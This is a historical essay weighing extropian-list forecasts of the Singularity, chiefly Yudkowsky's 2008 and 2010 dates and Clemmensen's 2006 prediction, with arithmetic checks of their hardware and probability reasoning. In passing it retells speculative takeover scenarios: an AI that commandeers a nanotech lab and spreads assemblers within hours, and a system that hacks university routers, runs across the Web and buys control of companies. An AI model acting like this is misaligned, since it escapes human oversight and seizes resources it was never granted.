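By January 2001, Yudkowsky thought he knew why his date had moved. Fehlinger had asked him whether the 2008 date depended on a software breakthrough or on a radically new kind of hardware. Fehlinger guessed software but hoped for hardware, because he doubted that all the computers on the planet in 2008 could together match the fine-grained complexity of a biological brain. Yudkowsky replied with four reasons for the move from 2025. None of them leads specifically to 2008, and he had first named that year more than three years earlier, so they are best read as his reasons for continuing to believe in it.

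Yudkowsky moved the date mainly because he no longer pictured the whole human race networking its computers to build a seed AI, an AI able to redesign itself. He wrote, "I figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network". A Beowulf network is a cluster of ordinary computers linked to work as one.

This reversed Yudkowsky's view of December 1996, when he doubted that an "unenhanced human" could design anything as complex as an AI architecture. He wanted people to work first on raising human intelligence, then on nanotechnology, then on faster computers, and last on AI. By September 1999 he had put AI first, because he thought anyone with a desktop computer, a compiler and an excellent mind could speed up its development, whereas quantum computing needed an expensive laboratory.

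A workable design would have been an excellent reason for Yudkowsky to bring the date forward, and a far better one than the trend in forecasts. Other list members had two chances to ask about it. In 1999 he pointed them to a long draft on AI design, which Matt Gingell skimmed. Gingell thought it differed little from classical AI, since it had a set of specialist modules connected by a central model of the world. He was also unmoved by the plan for the program to improve itself, arguing that a program that can understand and improve itself in an open-ended way has already solved the interesting part of the problem. This is a serious criticism of any date that depends on a seed AI. Self-improvement may explain how a modest AI becomes a great one, but someone must first build an AI good enough at programming to start, and the plan gave no reason to think this would happen quickly.

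In 2001 Samantha Atkins asked where she could find the write-up, the development plan and the funding. Yudkowsky replied that he had said he *thought* he knew how to do it, and had not claimed to have written it down, drawn up an architecture, raised money or hired anyone. He said the Singularity Institute would first get its tax exemption, then he would make the design concrete enough for "highly intelligent engineers" to start work, then the Institute would find money and people, and then the work would begin. So with seven years left before the predicted Singularity, the project had no code. The 2008 date depended mostly on his confidence in a design that nobody else could check.

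### The 200 Hz argument

The second reason was that Yudkowsky cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude". Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has time for only about a hundred sequential steps in half a second. A 2 GHz processor goes through ten million cycles in the time of one neural step. The brain makes up for its slowness by doing an enormous number of things at once. Yudkowsky concluded that it uses most of this parallel power to do in a single step what would naturally be a sequence of operations, and that a fast chip could simply carry out the sequence. He compared this to a spreadsheet, which would also need massive parallel power on a 200 Hz processor.

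A factor of a thousand is about 10 doublings, and a factor of ten thousand is about 13.3. The cut therefore removes 20 to 27 years from the wait for hardware with a two-year doubling time, or 15 to 20 years with the eighteen-month doubling time he had used in 1996.

Taking 20 to 27 years off 2021 would put the hardware between 1994 and 2001, in which case it already existed when he wrote. But 2021 depends on the eighteen-month rate, and one can't mix the two. Applied consistently to his figures of 1996, which were 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain and 10¹² for the computers of the day, the cut gives these dates:

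| Requirement after the cut | Doubling every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations per second | Late 2006 | Early 2010 |
| 10¹³ operations per second | Late 2001 | Mid-2003 |

If computing power doubled every eighteen months, as Yudkowsky assumed, a leading machine in January 2001 would have performed about 7 × 10¹² operations per second, two thirds of the lower requirement and a fifteenth of the higher one. At that rate, hardware would meet even the higher requirement by 2008, and after that only software could delay superintelligence.

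Three months later, Yudkowsky (2001) lowered the requirement again in *Human-level software crossover date*. He divided the cerebral cortex into 200 million minicolumns, which are bundles of about 100 neurons, and supposed that a computer could do the work of each one with 20 instructions every hundredth of a second. The whole cortex would then need 4 × 10¹¹ instructions per second, 1/250,000 of his 1996 figure. If this estimate was right, the fast computers of 1996 were already powerful enough, and only the software had been missing since then.

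He did not rely on that number for long, if he ever did. In the same message he said that AI and brains were too different for hardware comparisons to be much use. In August 2001 another member of the list estimated that about $10,000 would soon buy twice the power of the 32 processors at 2 GHz in an example Yudkowsky had once given. Yudkowsky answered that his example was only a minimum for starting development, and that if hardware equal to a brain cost so little, AI would probably exist already, "software problem or no". Yet if a processor completes one instruction per cycle, three of those $10,000 systems would meet the April figure. The original 32 processors would be 150 to 1,500 times too slow to meet the January figures. His estimates from that year differ by a factor of up to 250.

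### Testing the argument

Any count of the brain's operations per second already includes how often neurons fire, so their slowness alone is no reason to lower the count. The 200 Hz argument works only if a fast computer could do the same work without most of those operations.

A fast serial processor could do some of the brain's work with far fewer operations. Suppose the right response to a situation depends on the answers to fourteen yes-or-no questions. A fast processor can work through them one at a time and finish in fourteen steps. A brain with time for only one step would have to store a response for each of the 16,384 possible combinations of answers and check them all at once. The processor therefore uses about 1,200 times fewer operations, which is the kind of saving Yudkowsky claimed.

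Vision is different because every part of an image needs processing. The work is inherently parallel, and a serial processor has to do all of it. The overall saving therefore depends on how much of the brain's work resembles the fourteen questions and how much resembles vision, which Yudkowsky did not estimate. When Atkins asked for a write-up and evidence, Yudkowsky told her to write it up herself if she thought it was a good idea, and added that he was not making a career out of the argument any more than he had out of his earlier estimate.

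The April calculation allows 20 instructions per second for each neuron. By the figures he quoted for the cortex, a neuron has about 5,000 synapses, or connections with other neurons, so the computer would run one instruction per second for every 250 synapses. That could be enough if nearly everything the synapses do is redundant, but he gave no evidence that it is.

The January figures are easier to defend, because Moravec had reached them by another method. Cutting the requirement by three orders of magnitude gives 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's estimate from the late 1990s. Cutting it by four gives 10¹³, the figure that *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* uses in a speech it writes for the Moravec of *Mind Children*. Moravec compared the retina with working vision programs, so he was already counting what a reasonably efficient program needs. His agreement supports the lower requirement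 but not the explanation about 200 Hz, because a serial machine cannot shorten the kind of work the retina does.

A later essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, also favours a low requirement, concluding that one retail gaming graphics card would probably be plenty for a human-level AI running at human speed. It argues that the brain, despite having 100 trillion synapses, has learned no more than about 100 billion bits of information. This is another estimate, but it makes it seem reasonable to suspect, as Yudkowsky did, that comparisons with the brain overstate the hardware needed.

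All these figures are for the computing needed to run a mind once somebody has written it. Discovering how to write it could take far more. Yudkowsky accepted this in August 2001, when he said getting AI "without knowing what you're doing" would probably take substantially more hardware than the human mind has. Cheap hardware therefore brought the date forward only if his design was good.

He did try to measure the software. In the April message he guessed that 2% of the human genome is useful and that 30% of that specifies the brain, or about five megabytes. He divided the brain into areas and modules and arrived at 600 major subprojects and 25,000 components, with about 200 bytes of genome per component. He expected a real AI to need perhaps 15 to 40 large systems, compared with the brain's hundred. But the count applied only "*if* you know *exactly* what you're doing", and he didn't convert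 it into years of work, which the 2008 date required because it now depended on software.

By August he had also dropped the three or four years he had allowed between human-equivalent AI and the Singularity. He now expected the interval to be a couple of weeks, because an AI of human ability could rewrite its own software and take over more hardware. This brought the date forward a little further, but again it shortened only the period after someone had built the first AI.

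### Faster progress and an earlier deadline

Yudkowsky's third reason was that nanotechnology had moved "waay faster than I expected", and that cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the Singularity idea had too, to a lesser extent. He gave no examples and didn't say how many years each took off his estimate. Finney had been much less impressed with nanotechnology when the two discussed it in November 1996. He thought it would be very hard to build an assembler, a machine that puts things together atom by atom, without already having one. Each assembler would contain millions of atoms, and he saw little progress since researchers had spelled out "IBM" with a few. Nanotechnology could have moved faster than Yudkowsky expected and still have been decades away from an assembler.

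The fourth reason was that he began asking a different question. He used to wonder how ludicrous it was to think he would ever collect a cent from Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked how soon he had to do something if he wanted it finished before the Singularity. He was born in 1979, so a Singularity in 2010 and one in 2040 would make his pension equally irrelevant, and the old question gave him no reason to care about the early part of the range. But someone with work to finish before the Singularity has to plan for the earliest date it might arrive. That is sensible planning, but it moves the date without any new information about when the Singularity will happen.

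## Were 2005, 2008 and 2010 forecasts or targets?

Yudkowsky gave all three years as dates for the Singularity, but he meant different things by them. He hoped for a Singularity in 2005 if someone gave him a lot of money. He set 2010 as a deadline because he feared that someone would invent nanotechnology around then. He gave 2008 as a forecast in 1997, used it in a hopeful story in 1999, and was forecasting it again by January 2001.

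### The plan for 2010

*SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the 1 January 2000 message announcing *The Plan to Singularity* to the extropians list, gave the target date as 2010, "assuming we get started soon". Yudkowsky explained in the plan that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. The target of 2010, or preferably 2005, was the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, "not the most likely date". He thought nobody could count on finishing by 2005, or on being able to wait until 2020.

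Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he planned for volunteers to build an open-source AI, whose code anyone could read and improve. It would start as a tool that helped programmers find their mistakes. If it made software cheaper, companies would adopt it and pay for better versions, and an industry would grow around it as quickly as the Web had. A nonprofit institute would then pay for the final seed AI.

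### The race with nanotechnology

The deadline comes from an appendix on "navigation", Yudkowsky's word for the skill of choosing between possible futures. His argument has five steps:

- At the current rate of progress, nanotechnology will arrive in about 2010 and AI in about 2020.
- Nanotechnology will quickly lead to a war that kills most people and perhaps everyone.
- A mind more intelligent than any human could prevent this.
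- AI is the only route to such a mind that people can speed up enough.
- They should therefore finish the AI by 2010, and sooner if possible.

Yudkowsky labelled the dates in the first step "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity". Each was his guess at when a technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort and none of the other technologies on his list came first. For nanotechnology, he started from the 2015 date that *Wired* had quoted in 1995 from Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea. He himself put the chance at 65% between 2007 and 2015 and 95% between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. After reports of new breakthroughs and investment, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 "or earlier".

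These figures show why he preferred 2005. If the 35% outside the years 2007 to 2015 divides equally between earlier and later dates, and the whole curve moves two years earlier along with its midpoint, nanotechnology has about a one-in-six chance of arriving before 2005. An AI finished at the start of 2005 would therefore arrive before nanotechnology about five times in six, while one finished in 2010 would do so only about half the time. Yudkowsky wrote that planning for 2010 would give "a good chance" of winning, which is more optimistic than his own numbers support.

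In March 1999 Yudkowsky had given the list bleaker dates. His most realistic estimates were 2020 for a seed AI and before 2015 for a nanotechnological war. His most optimistic estimate for his own AI project was 2006, but he thought the war could come as early as 2003. The war came first in both cases, so humanity would need both fast progress on AI and a late war to survive. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at most.

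The prediction of war had the least support. Yudkowsky admitted in the plan that he found the descent into chaos difficult to visualise, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely and that nanotechnological weapons lack them, which is a reason to worry but doesn't establish that war would follow within a few years. When a list member mocked his figures, Yudkowsky replied that Earth obviously had at least a 1% chance of being destroyed, "so why not a 10% chance, or a 70% chance". His reply defends the possibility of a high figure but gives no reason to choose one.

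The argument also holds only if superintelligence is less dangerous than nanotechnology. An extropian who posted as den Otter answered the March 1999 message by calling nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and much less threatening than minds beyond human understanding. If he was right about this, building superintelligence first would make things worse. He wanted to go into space and delay the Singularity until he himself could transcend. Yudkowsky had argued that AI minds were not certain to be any less friendly than enhanced human ones, and that a human could not become the first such mind until about 2040. These are reasons to prefer AI to uploading, but they do not show that AI would be safer than nanotechnology.

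His dates more easily explain why he chose AI over other routes. He expected uploading in 2040, thirty years after nanotechnology, and thought it harder to speed up. He expected AI only ten years after nanotechnology and thought it relatively easy to speed up. Even so, the plan required doing twenty years of work in ten to meet the target, or in five to meet the date he preferred. He called having a seed AI ready by 2010, "much less 2005", a "zero-to-sixty stunt".

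Yudkowsky planned for losing the race against nanotechnology. He wrote that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005, which he called "not impossible" but "damned tenuous". As fallbacks, he proposed survival stations in space and a "brute-force" seed AI, which people would design in advance and run as soon as nanotechnology-based computers existed. The AI's enormous speed would have to make up for its lack of intelligence. These proposals are good evidence that he didn't simply expect to finish by 2010.

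### The story that ends in January 2008

Between the bleak forecast and the plan, Yudkowsky posted a much more optimistic schedule. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a message to the list dated 18 October 1999, set out what he called his "hoped-for timeline". Little happens in it until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute asks to use "Planetary Computing Day", a custom it has already established in which the world donates its spare computing power to a charity on the eighth of each month. The Institute says it is testing an AI and carefully avoids mentioning the Singularity.

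The program starts on 8 January 2008, and at 9 a.m. Eastern time it begins redesigning itself wholesale. By 10 a.m. it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, and by 11 a.m. the assembler it has built is copying itself throughout the atmosphere. The Singularity occurs at 2 p.m., five hours after the breakthrough, with "no time to panic".

The thread's title probably influenced the story's date. A hundred months from October 1999 ends in February 2008, so the date falls just inside the period under discussion. In 1997 Yudkowsky had called 2008 the most probable year, so he presumably thought the date possible. But seven weeks before posting the story, he had said that AI researchers would need until 2020 without him, and he ended the story by saying that this was how "we *ought* to run things" (emphasis added). The story described a hope, so the Singularity's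 failure to occur in January 2008 doesn't refute it.

Yudkowsky cared more about how the Singularity would happen than when. He had sketched the same sequence in August 1999 without a date, adding "Or at least that's the idea." In the plan, he gave up the worldwide computer network, mainly because it would make a tempting target for protesters and regulators, and wanted to run the final program on rented supercomputers instead.

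### A hundred million dollars a year

Yudkowsky distinguished targets from forecasts most sharply in a remark about his own dates. "I do not 'project' when the Singularity will occur," he wrote. "I have a 'target date'." He would like it to occur in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving that through AI if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He added that the Singularity Institute would like to finish in 2008 or so. The remark probably dates from after July 2000, because it includes the Institute's aim.

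The statement about 2005 is a conditional forecast of what would probably be possible with a certain budget. Yudkowsky never received that budget, so the passing of 2005 didn't test the forecast. He wasn't expecting the money either. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he estimated that starting work would take about $100,000 and that $300,000 would keep the project alive for at least three years. That is $100,000 a year, a thousandth of the budget in the 2005 forecast. He also warned that an institute with a couple of dozen staff might not be enough to reach the Singularity by 2005 or 2010.

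His claim that he did not project is wrong as a description of what he had written over these years. In October 1997 he had called 2008 the most probable date, and in January 2001 he included 2008 in a list of his changed opinions, under the words "When the Singularity will occur". He may have meant only that he had stopped making projections for the time being, or that he disliked the passive attitude he associated with the word.

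### From 2005 to 2020

In January 2002, Yudkowsky predicted that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that his real guess was around 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened this range until the Singularity didn't seem very likely to fall outside it. The writer Kevin Kelly later quoted 2005 as Yudkowsky's prediction, but it was the date before which Yudkowsky thought the Singularity unlikely.

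"Not very likely" could mean many things, but in October 2001 he had put nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020. He didn't say how it was spread within those years. If it followed a symmetrical bell curve, his chances for the Singularity would have been roughly:

| Period | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2005 | 8% |
| By the end of 2010 | 34% |
| 2008 to 2015 | 58% |
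| After 2020 | 5% |

The curve is only an illustration, and its midpoint is the start of 2013. A curve that peaked in 2008 or 2010 and had a longer tail afterwards would make the earlier dates more likely.

The 90% estimate is also hard to reconcile with his March 1999 estimate that humanity had a 30% chance of survival. If there is a 70% chance that humanity dies out first, the Singularity cannot have a 90% chance of arriving by 2020. Either he had become much more hopeful in two and a half years, or he gave the range assuming that humanity would survive to reach the Singularity.

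Widening the range was better than giving only the guess, but it could not correct a mistake in the reasoning behind the guess, because Yudkowsky judged which dates were unlikely using the same beliefs about AI that had given him 2008 to 2015. If AI needed discoveries he hadn't thought of, the guess and the limits would both be too early. The hardware calculation alone could give dates as late as 2050 with defensible inputs, even without allowing time for the software, so a 5% chance for the years after 2020 was far too low.

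### Does calling it a target excuse the date?

It sometimes makes sense to set a target earlier than the work would usually be finished. If engineers learn that a mine will flood on Friday, they will try to get everyone out by Thursday, even if the work normally takes two weeks. Thursday is the right target, and missing it would not show that they had misjudged the work. Yudkowsky's 2010 date was a target of this kind. He said so when he announced it, and before 2010 he also gave his reason and published a later date for when AI would arrive at the then-current rate of progress.

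His theory of navigation also explains why someone might work towards a date they expect to miss. The appendix gives a simplified formula for comparing actions, which multiplies the probability of each future by its value. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used the arithmetic, only rules of thumb drawn from it. In his example, one action leads to a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, and another to chances of 20% and 45%. The second lowers the chance of war by ten percentage points and the chance of the Singularity by five, so it is better if the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good, compared with a future with neither. One of his rules of thumb was to judge an action by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how high they are. By that rule, a plan that will probably fail can still be worth following if the stakes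 are high enough.

But if an AI project following a plan has only one chance in a million of finishing by 2010, the plan can have raised that chance by at most one in a million. Yudkowsky intended to spend his life on the plan and was asking others for money and work, so he must have thought the chance was much higher than that. The target therefore implied a forecast, though a weaker one than "the Singularity will occur in 2010". On the bell curve above, his chance of success by then would have been about one in three, which is high enough to justify setting a target but is still an estimate he could have got badly wrong.

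The 2010 deadline was also a forecast, because Yudkowsky chose it based on when he expected nanotechnology to arrive. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, quotes an essay Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and called its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty. Neither the assemblers nor the war had come by 2010, or by 2020, the end of the range to which he had given a 95% probability. His estimate assumed that no Singularity would happen first, and none did, so the estimate was wrong. Calling 2010 a target excuses him for not having built an AI by then, but not for wrongly predicting that the world would need one by then.

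The evidence favours reading 2008 as a forecast, because Yudkowsky used his expected dates to advise someone else. In January 2001, Fehlinger joked that the Singularity was now due before he had paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky told him not to count on escaping the mortgage, because the range still went up to 2020, but said that 2025 was so far beyond "the point of expected Singularity" that he could rely on it having happened by then.

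Garfinkel reaches the same verdict on another 2001 statement, about the Singularity Institute's own project. Its "best guess" was that the Institute's final-stage AI would become more than human between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He lists this among his "fairly clearcut" examples of failed predictions, though he warns that he chose the examples to show Yudkowsky's record at its worst. The passage described the estimate as "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". That makes the forecast less confident, but a best guess about when something will happen is still a forecast. The most likely years had passed by the end of 2010, and the whole range by the end of 2020.

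Yudkowsky had given 2020 as the date for AI without his help. That is compatible with a forecast of 2008, because he thought his work would save roughly twelve years.

By April 2001 Yudkowsky had abandoned most of the plan for meeting the 2010 target. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the Institute's founding, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He credited a better understanding of seed AI, which might make the project cheaper than he had thought. He had originally argued in the same document that a private effort probably couldn't move fast enough and that no single project could afford to build a mind. A small team was now supposed to finish at about the same time as he had planned for an open-source movement supported by a new industry. The need to finish before nanotechnology arrived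 had probably done more to set the date than any estimate of how long the work would take.

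## What dates did other writers on the extropians list give, and why?

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come within ten years. Yudkowsky, whose own date was 2008, knew of no one else who expected it by 2006. Clemmensen's argument did not depend on computers matching the brain or on anyone discovering how to program a mind. Most of the other dates given on the list fell between 2015 and 2050.

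### A programmer with better tools

Clemmensen wrote in *Paths to the Singularity* only that the Singularity would come "in the near future". He set a deadline of ten years from the essay in a later note, which is quoted by Damien Broderick, a writer who calls the Singularity "the Spike". According to Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, Clemmensen expected an internet-based superintelligence to emerge before 1 May 2006.

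The essay begins with the routes other people had proposed. Clemmensen couldn't see how genetic engineering would produce much cleverer people quickly. Brain implants assumed that the brain has untapped potential, which he considered unproven. AI research looked to him, as an outsider, almost entirely academic, with major gaps still to fill. Nanotechnology might work, mainly by making computers in enormous numbers. He thought a partnership between a person and a computer would get there first, in five stages:

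1. Programmers combine existing kinds of software into one system. The person sets goals, recognises patterns and makes decisions, while the computer stores and retrieves information, calculates and displays the results.
2. The person and the computer together become slightly more creative at technical work than the most intelligent human.
3. The pair rewrites its own software and spreads until it is making the best possible use of every computer on the internet. This takes a few hours at most.
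4. It buys control of suitable companies, orders machine tools and more computers, and uses the tools to build more tools. A mind of human ability would need between a few days and three weeks for this, but the pair might need only hours.
5. It builds nanotechnological assemblers, and after that nobody can predict what it does.

Broderick also quotes a more colourful version that Clemmensen called the "SuperIntelligence Dream". In it, an MIT student connects a program that helps people make decisions to a store of knowledge and a graphical display at two in the morning. He tests the system by using it to improve itself. By about four he is breaking into the university's routers, and by six he is running on the whole Web. When the stock exchange closes that afternoon, he controls a collection of companies.

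Clemmensen thought this needed no breakthrough in AI or neuroscience because the person would do whatever computers could not. The equipment already existed. Video games such as *Doom* showed that an ordinary screen could present information as fast as a player could absorb it, and a joystick and microphone would be enough for the replies. Each piece of software was also useful on its own, so people could develop it in small steps. Programmers were already working on everything the first stage required, which is the best part of the argument because it explains why the wait might be short.

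It doesn't explain why the wait should be ten years. Clemmensen suggested that an initial project might list the possible approaches and estimate the time and effort each would take, so he probably hadn't made such an estimate himself.

### Where the argument is weakest

"The software is the hard part," Clemmensen wrote. It had to turn any technical problem into a moving three-dimensional picture that made sense to the viewer. He admitted that he knew little about decision-support software, one of the main components. In July 1998 Bryan Moss asked him where a breakthrough in software development might come from, and Clemmensen referred him to the essay. Moss had pointed out that computers were already helping to design software, and suggested that programmers would need something like AI just to keep up the current rate of growth in complexity.

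Even if someone had written the software, the third stage would not have followed from the second. Clemmensen defined intelligence as technical creativity. By that definition, a programmer with a compiler, which translates readable code into machine instructions, was already more intelligent than any unaided human. Programmers had been using their tools to write better tools for decades, and this had produced steady progress but no explosion. Clemmensen gave no reason to think his system would be different.

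The person in the partnership would also limit its speed. Suppose an improvement takes ten hours, one of which the person spends making decisions. Even an infinitely fast computer could only cut the total to one hour, so the pair could never work more than ten times as fast as before.

In May 1998 Clemmensen wrote that the superintelligence might choose to separate from its human component. That would remove the limit, but the computer would then have to set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, jobs he had given to the person because computers could not yet do them. The runaway growth therefore depends on the breakthrough in AI that the partnership was supposed to make unnecessary. The pair might make that breakthrough itself, but his "few hours" would then include solving a problem that had occupied AI researchers for forty years.

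Eugene Leitl, whom Clemmensen had jokingly suggested as the only other member of the "radical singulatarian community", disagreed with him about the human's role and about the hardware. Leitl thought the human was "just the primer". In his view, a small program with no awareness could take over within minutes on a good enough network, and would then no longer need its programmer. Clemmensen had considered the hardware of 1996 adequate, but Leitl thought even the network of 1998 was far too weak. A clever hacker could already write a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, but it could do nothing very constructive once it had spread. Leitl wanted powerful reconfigurable chips in every cellar, connected by links of several gigabits a second.

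Robin Hanson objected that people had been connecting computers to the internet for years without any conspicuous takeoff, and Broderick reports that Hanson called the scenario "wishful thinking". The lack of a takeoff is good evidence against the idea that a large enough network will become intelligent on its own. It is weaker evidence against Clemmensen's prediction, which also required a particular combination of programs.

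### Two models and no date

In January 2002, a little over four years before his predicted date, Clemmensen defended the prediction in a message to the list but conceded that the date had been arbitrary. He offered two ways of thinking about the approach of the Singularity.

In the first model, exponential change drives the Singularity, and most people will not notice it in the data until the event is very close. In an earlier passage that Broderick quotes, he took this idea further, saying that most of the necessary growth in knowledge and capacity will happen in the final year, so it is "illogical" for anybody to agree with him or anyone else who names a date ten years ahead. Broderick found this reasoning persuasive "even if the dating was preposterous".

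The claim about the final year depends on the doubling time. If capacity doubles every eighteen months, only 37% of all the growth up to the Singularity happens in the last year. The share is half if capacity doubles every year and three quarters if it doubles every six months. Clemmensen said that technology was advancing exponentially "or faster", but "the bulk" of the change falls in the last year only if capacity is doubling at least once a year by then.

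Exponential growth is also easy to see long in advance on a graph where each step up the axis is a doubling, because steady growth appears as a straight line. Moravec had used such lines to estimate when computers would match the brain. Clemmensen could have made his first model testable by naming a quantity, such as the amount of working software a programmer produces in a year, and the level it had to reach by 2006. Slow growth in that quantity between 1996 and 2002 would then have counted against the model. In 1998 he himself called the productivity of software and hardware development "horrible".

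In the second model, the Singularity is like a "phase change", as when very cold water suddenly freezes around a single seed crystal. The world's computers provide all the resources a superintelligence needs, and only one breakthrough is missing, which an individual or a small group could make without warning. As computing capacity grows, the breakthrough needed becomes smaller and easier to stumble on.

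The second model predicts that the world will look normal until the day of the breakthrough, so almost nothing before 2006 could have refuted it. The one trend Clemmensen cited in its favour, the growth of computing capacity, would have looked the same whether or not a Singularity was coming. He didn't say how large a breakthrough would have been needed in 1996 or how quickly the required size was shrinking, so the model is as consistent with a Singularity in 2050 as with one in 2006.

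The passing years should still have made Clemmensen less confident. Suppose that in 1996 he had given the Singularity a 90% chance of beginning within ten years, and thought the chance of its beginning in any given month would stay the same until it began. By the date of his message, nearly six of the ten years had passed, and the chance of its beginning before the deadline would have fallen to about 63%. If the chance of a breakthrough grew with computing capacity, more of the probability would lie in the later years, and the fall would be smaller but not zero. He wrote that he still believed he had been correct.

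Clemmensen also took comfort from other people's forecasts. As far as he could tell, everyone who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier, towards his own. Yudkowsky did move his dates earlier in 1997. But in October 2001 Yudkowsky described his estimate as a curve peaking between 2008 and 2010, and three days before Clemmensen's message he gave 2008 to 2015 as the more likely period, which is no earlier and possibly a little later.

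Clemmensen's behaviour suggests that he was less certain than he sounded. In October 2001 he told the list that he was "still on track for 2006", but also that he and his wife were saving to retire in about 2015 and to send their youngest daughter to college from 2008. He explained that his projection might be wrong, and that money would mean nothing after a Singularity anyway. The next day he warned Samantha Atkins, who wanted people to change themselves and society first, that she had "at most 20 years". That set a limit of 2021, fifteen years after his own date and close to the end of Yudkowsky's range.

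### The dates other people gave

That October, a member called Spike Jones had proposed naming the schools of thought about the date. He expected the Singularity in about fifty years, around 2051. Clemmensen replied with a short survey of opinion, listing himself at 2006, Yudkowsky at 2008 and most "mainstream" projections between 2020 and 2050, though he had the impression that newer ones fell between 2015 and 2020. He called his own date extreme. He was relying on his impression of other people's views, not a count, but he had no reason to exaggerate how isolated he was.

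Two hours later Yudkowsky objected to having a single year attributed to him and gave the curve that peaked between 2008 and 2010. He meant it to hold only if there was no war or anti-technological uprising and the Singularity Institute existed.

Jones's date was outside the range Yudkowsky would consider. In July 2001 Yudkowsky had written that a Singularity as late as 2030 was too unlikely for him to give it "any real probability". He thought that if something unexpected went wrong, the delay would last until 2020. A member who posted as Reason found such certainty implausible and asked for arguments based on numbers and facts. Yudkowsky replied that if the numbers have enough slack to prove anything, mathematical projection is the wrong method, and that he was going by his feel for the technologies. He was right that the numbers had that much slack, but this was a reason to give a wider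 range of dates.

Singularitarians, who wanted to bring the Singularity about, disagreed about when it would happen. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide to their views, gives a range from the time of writing to about 2030. Some thought it could happen immediately because the hardware already existed and only the software was missing, a view close to Clemmensen's. The earliest predictions of a "hard take-off", meaning a very sudden Singularity, were for 2005 to 2010. Dates before 2010 were therefore early even among singularitarians.

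Some members thought that nobody should name a date. In October 2000 one of them wrote that the Singularity might happen by 2020, or in 2520, or tomorrow if some obscure line of research succeeded. He thought there was a reasonable chance it would happen in his lifetime. He objected only to saying that it would come before a given year, because AI researchers had repeatedly embarrassed themselves by doing so.

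One date in Broderick's survey was probably a joke. In a talk in San Diego in February 1995, Vinge said that some fans of the Singularity had formed a "2014 Club", and added with a smile that the exact day was 13 May. Broderick gives Vinge's own expectation as "perhaps 2025 or 2030", which is the late end of a range that began in 2005. Broderick was wary of such predictions. He rated the supposed curve of progress towards the Singularity 5 on a ten-point scale of "bogosity", on which the flat-earth theory scored 10.

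### Bets and prices

Traders on the Foresight Exchange, a prediction market, also bet on when someone would win the Feynman Grand Prize. The prize was for building two devices, a robot arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and a calculating device that fits inside a cube half that width. Finney (2002), who had set up the claim on the exchange in 1996, thought that winning would take nearly Singularity-level technology, or would mean that the Singularity was very near. The market's estimate was between the late 2020s and about 2030 for the first couple of years, around 2020 from 1999, and 2018 in March 2002.

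Drexler's Foresight Institute had run a market of its own on the prize from spring 1999 until 2001. Chris Hibbert, who reported its prices to the list, thought they showed a stable consensus:

| Prize won by | Buyers offered | Sellers asked | Midpoint read as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25 | 30 | 28% |
| 2015 | 40 | 50 | 45% |
| 2020 | 65 | 75 | 70% |

These traders were betting through an organisation devoted to nanotechnology, so they were probably more optimistic than the public. Yet they put the chance of the prize being won by 2010 at little more than one in four, while Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology at least even odds of arriving by that year. The comparison is rough, because useful nanotechnology could arrive without anyone building the two devices the prize required, but it suggests that his deadline was early even among people who expected nanotechnology soon.

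Finney was replying to a member called Harvey, who had offered to bet any number of people $10,000 that the Singularity would not occur by 1 January 2010, and had joked that this could be his new retirement plan. The offer was a poor test of what people believed, because anyone who agreed with Clemmensen that money would be meaningless after the Singularity could win only when the winnings were worthless. To attract such a person, Harvey would have had to pay first and collect a larger sum in 2010 if the Singularity had not occurred.

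### How common were the early dates?

Very few people are on record as expecting the Singularity before 2010, although the extropians list and its regional and topical offshoots had thousands of subscribers, according to J. Hughes in *The Politics of Transhumanism*. Hughes also claimed that most extropians had adopted "a form of millennial apocalyptic" that they called the Singularity, a description that Yudkowsky rejected as prejudicial. Even if Hughes was right that the belief was common, a believer could, like Jones, expect the Singularity in fifty years.

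Early dates were even rarer outside the list. Broderick describes a US Air Force study of June 1996 that tried to imagine the world of 2025. More than two hundred people took part, and the organisers consulted another two thousand over the internet. The 3,300-page report set out six scenarios, none of which included anything like a Singularity.

An archive of messages makes early dates look more common than they were, because people with an unusual opinion have more reason to write about it. Suppose a list has 1,000 readers, ten of whom expect the Singularity within a decade. If five of those ten post their dates, and one in a hundred of the other readers posts a later one, the archive will contain five early dates and about ten late ones. About a third of the dates in the archive would be early, although only 1% of readers held such a view. Some people with early dates may have kept quiet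 for fear of looking foolish, which would reduce the effect, but Clemmensen and Yudkowsky both stated theirs openly.

Striking dates also attract replies that repeat them, both on mailing lists and elsewhere. In June 2002, when members discussed a *New Scientist* item on the possibility of a Singularity by 2010, Finney looked up an earlier timeline by the futurologist Ian Pearson. Its first ten biotechnology and medical predictions were due by 2001, and Finney didn't think any had come true on a wide scale. He concluded that people seem more interested in being entertained by futurists than informed.

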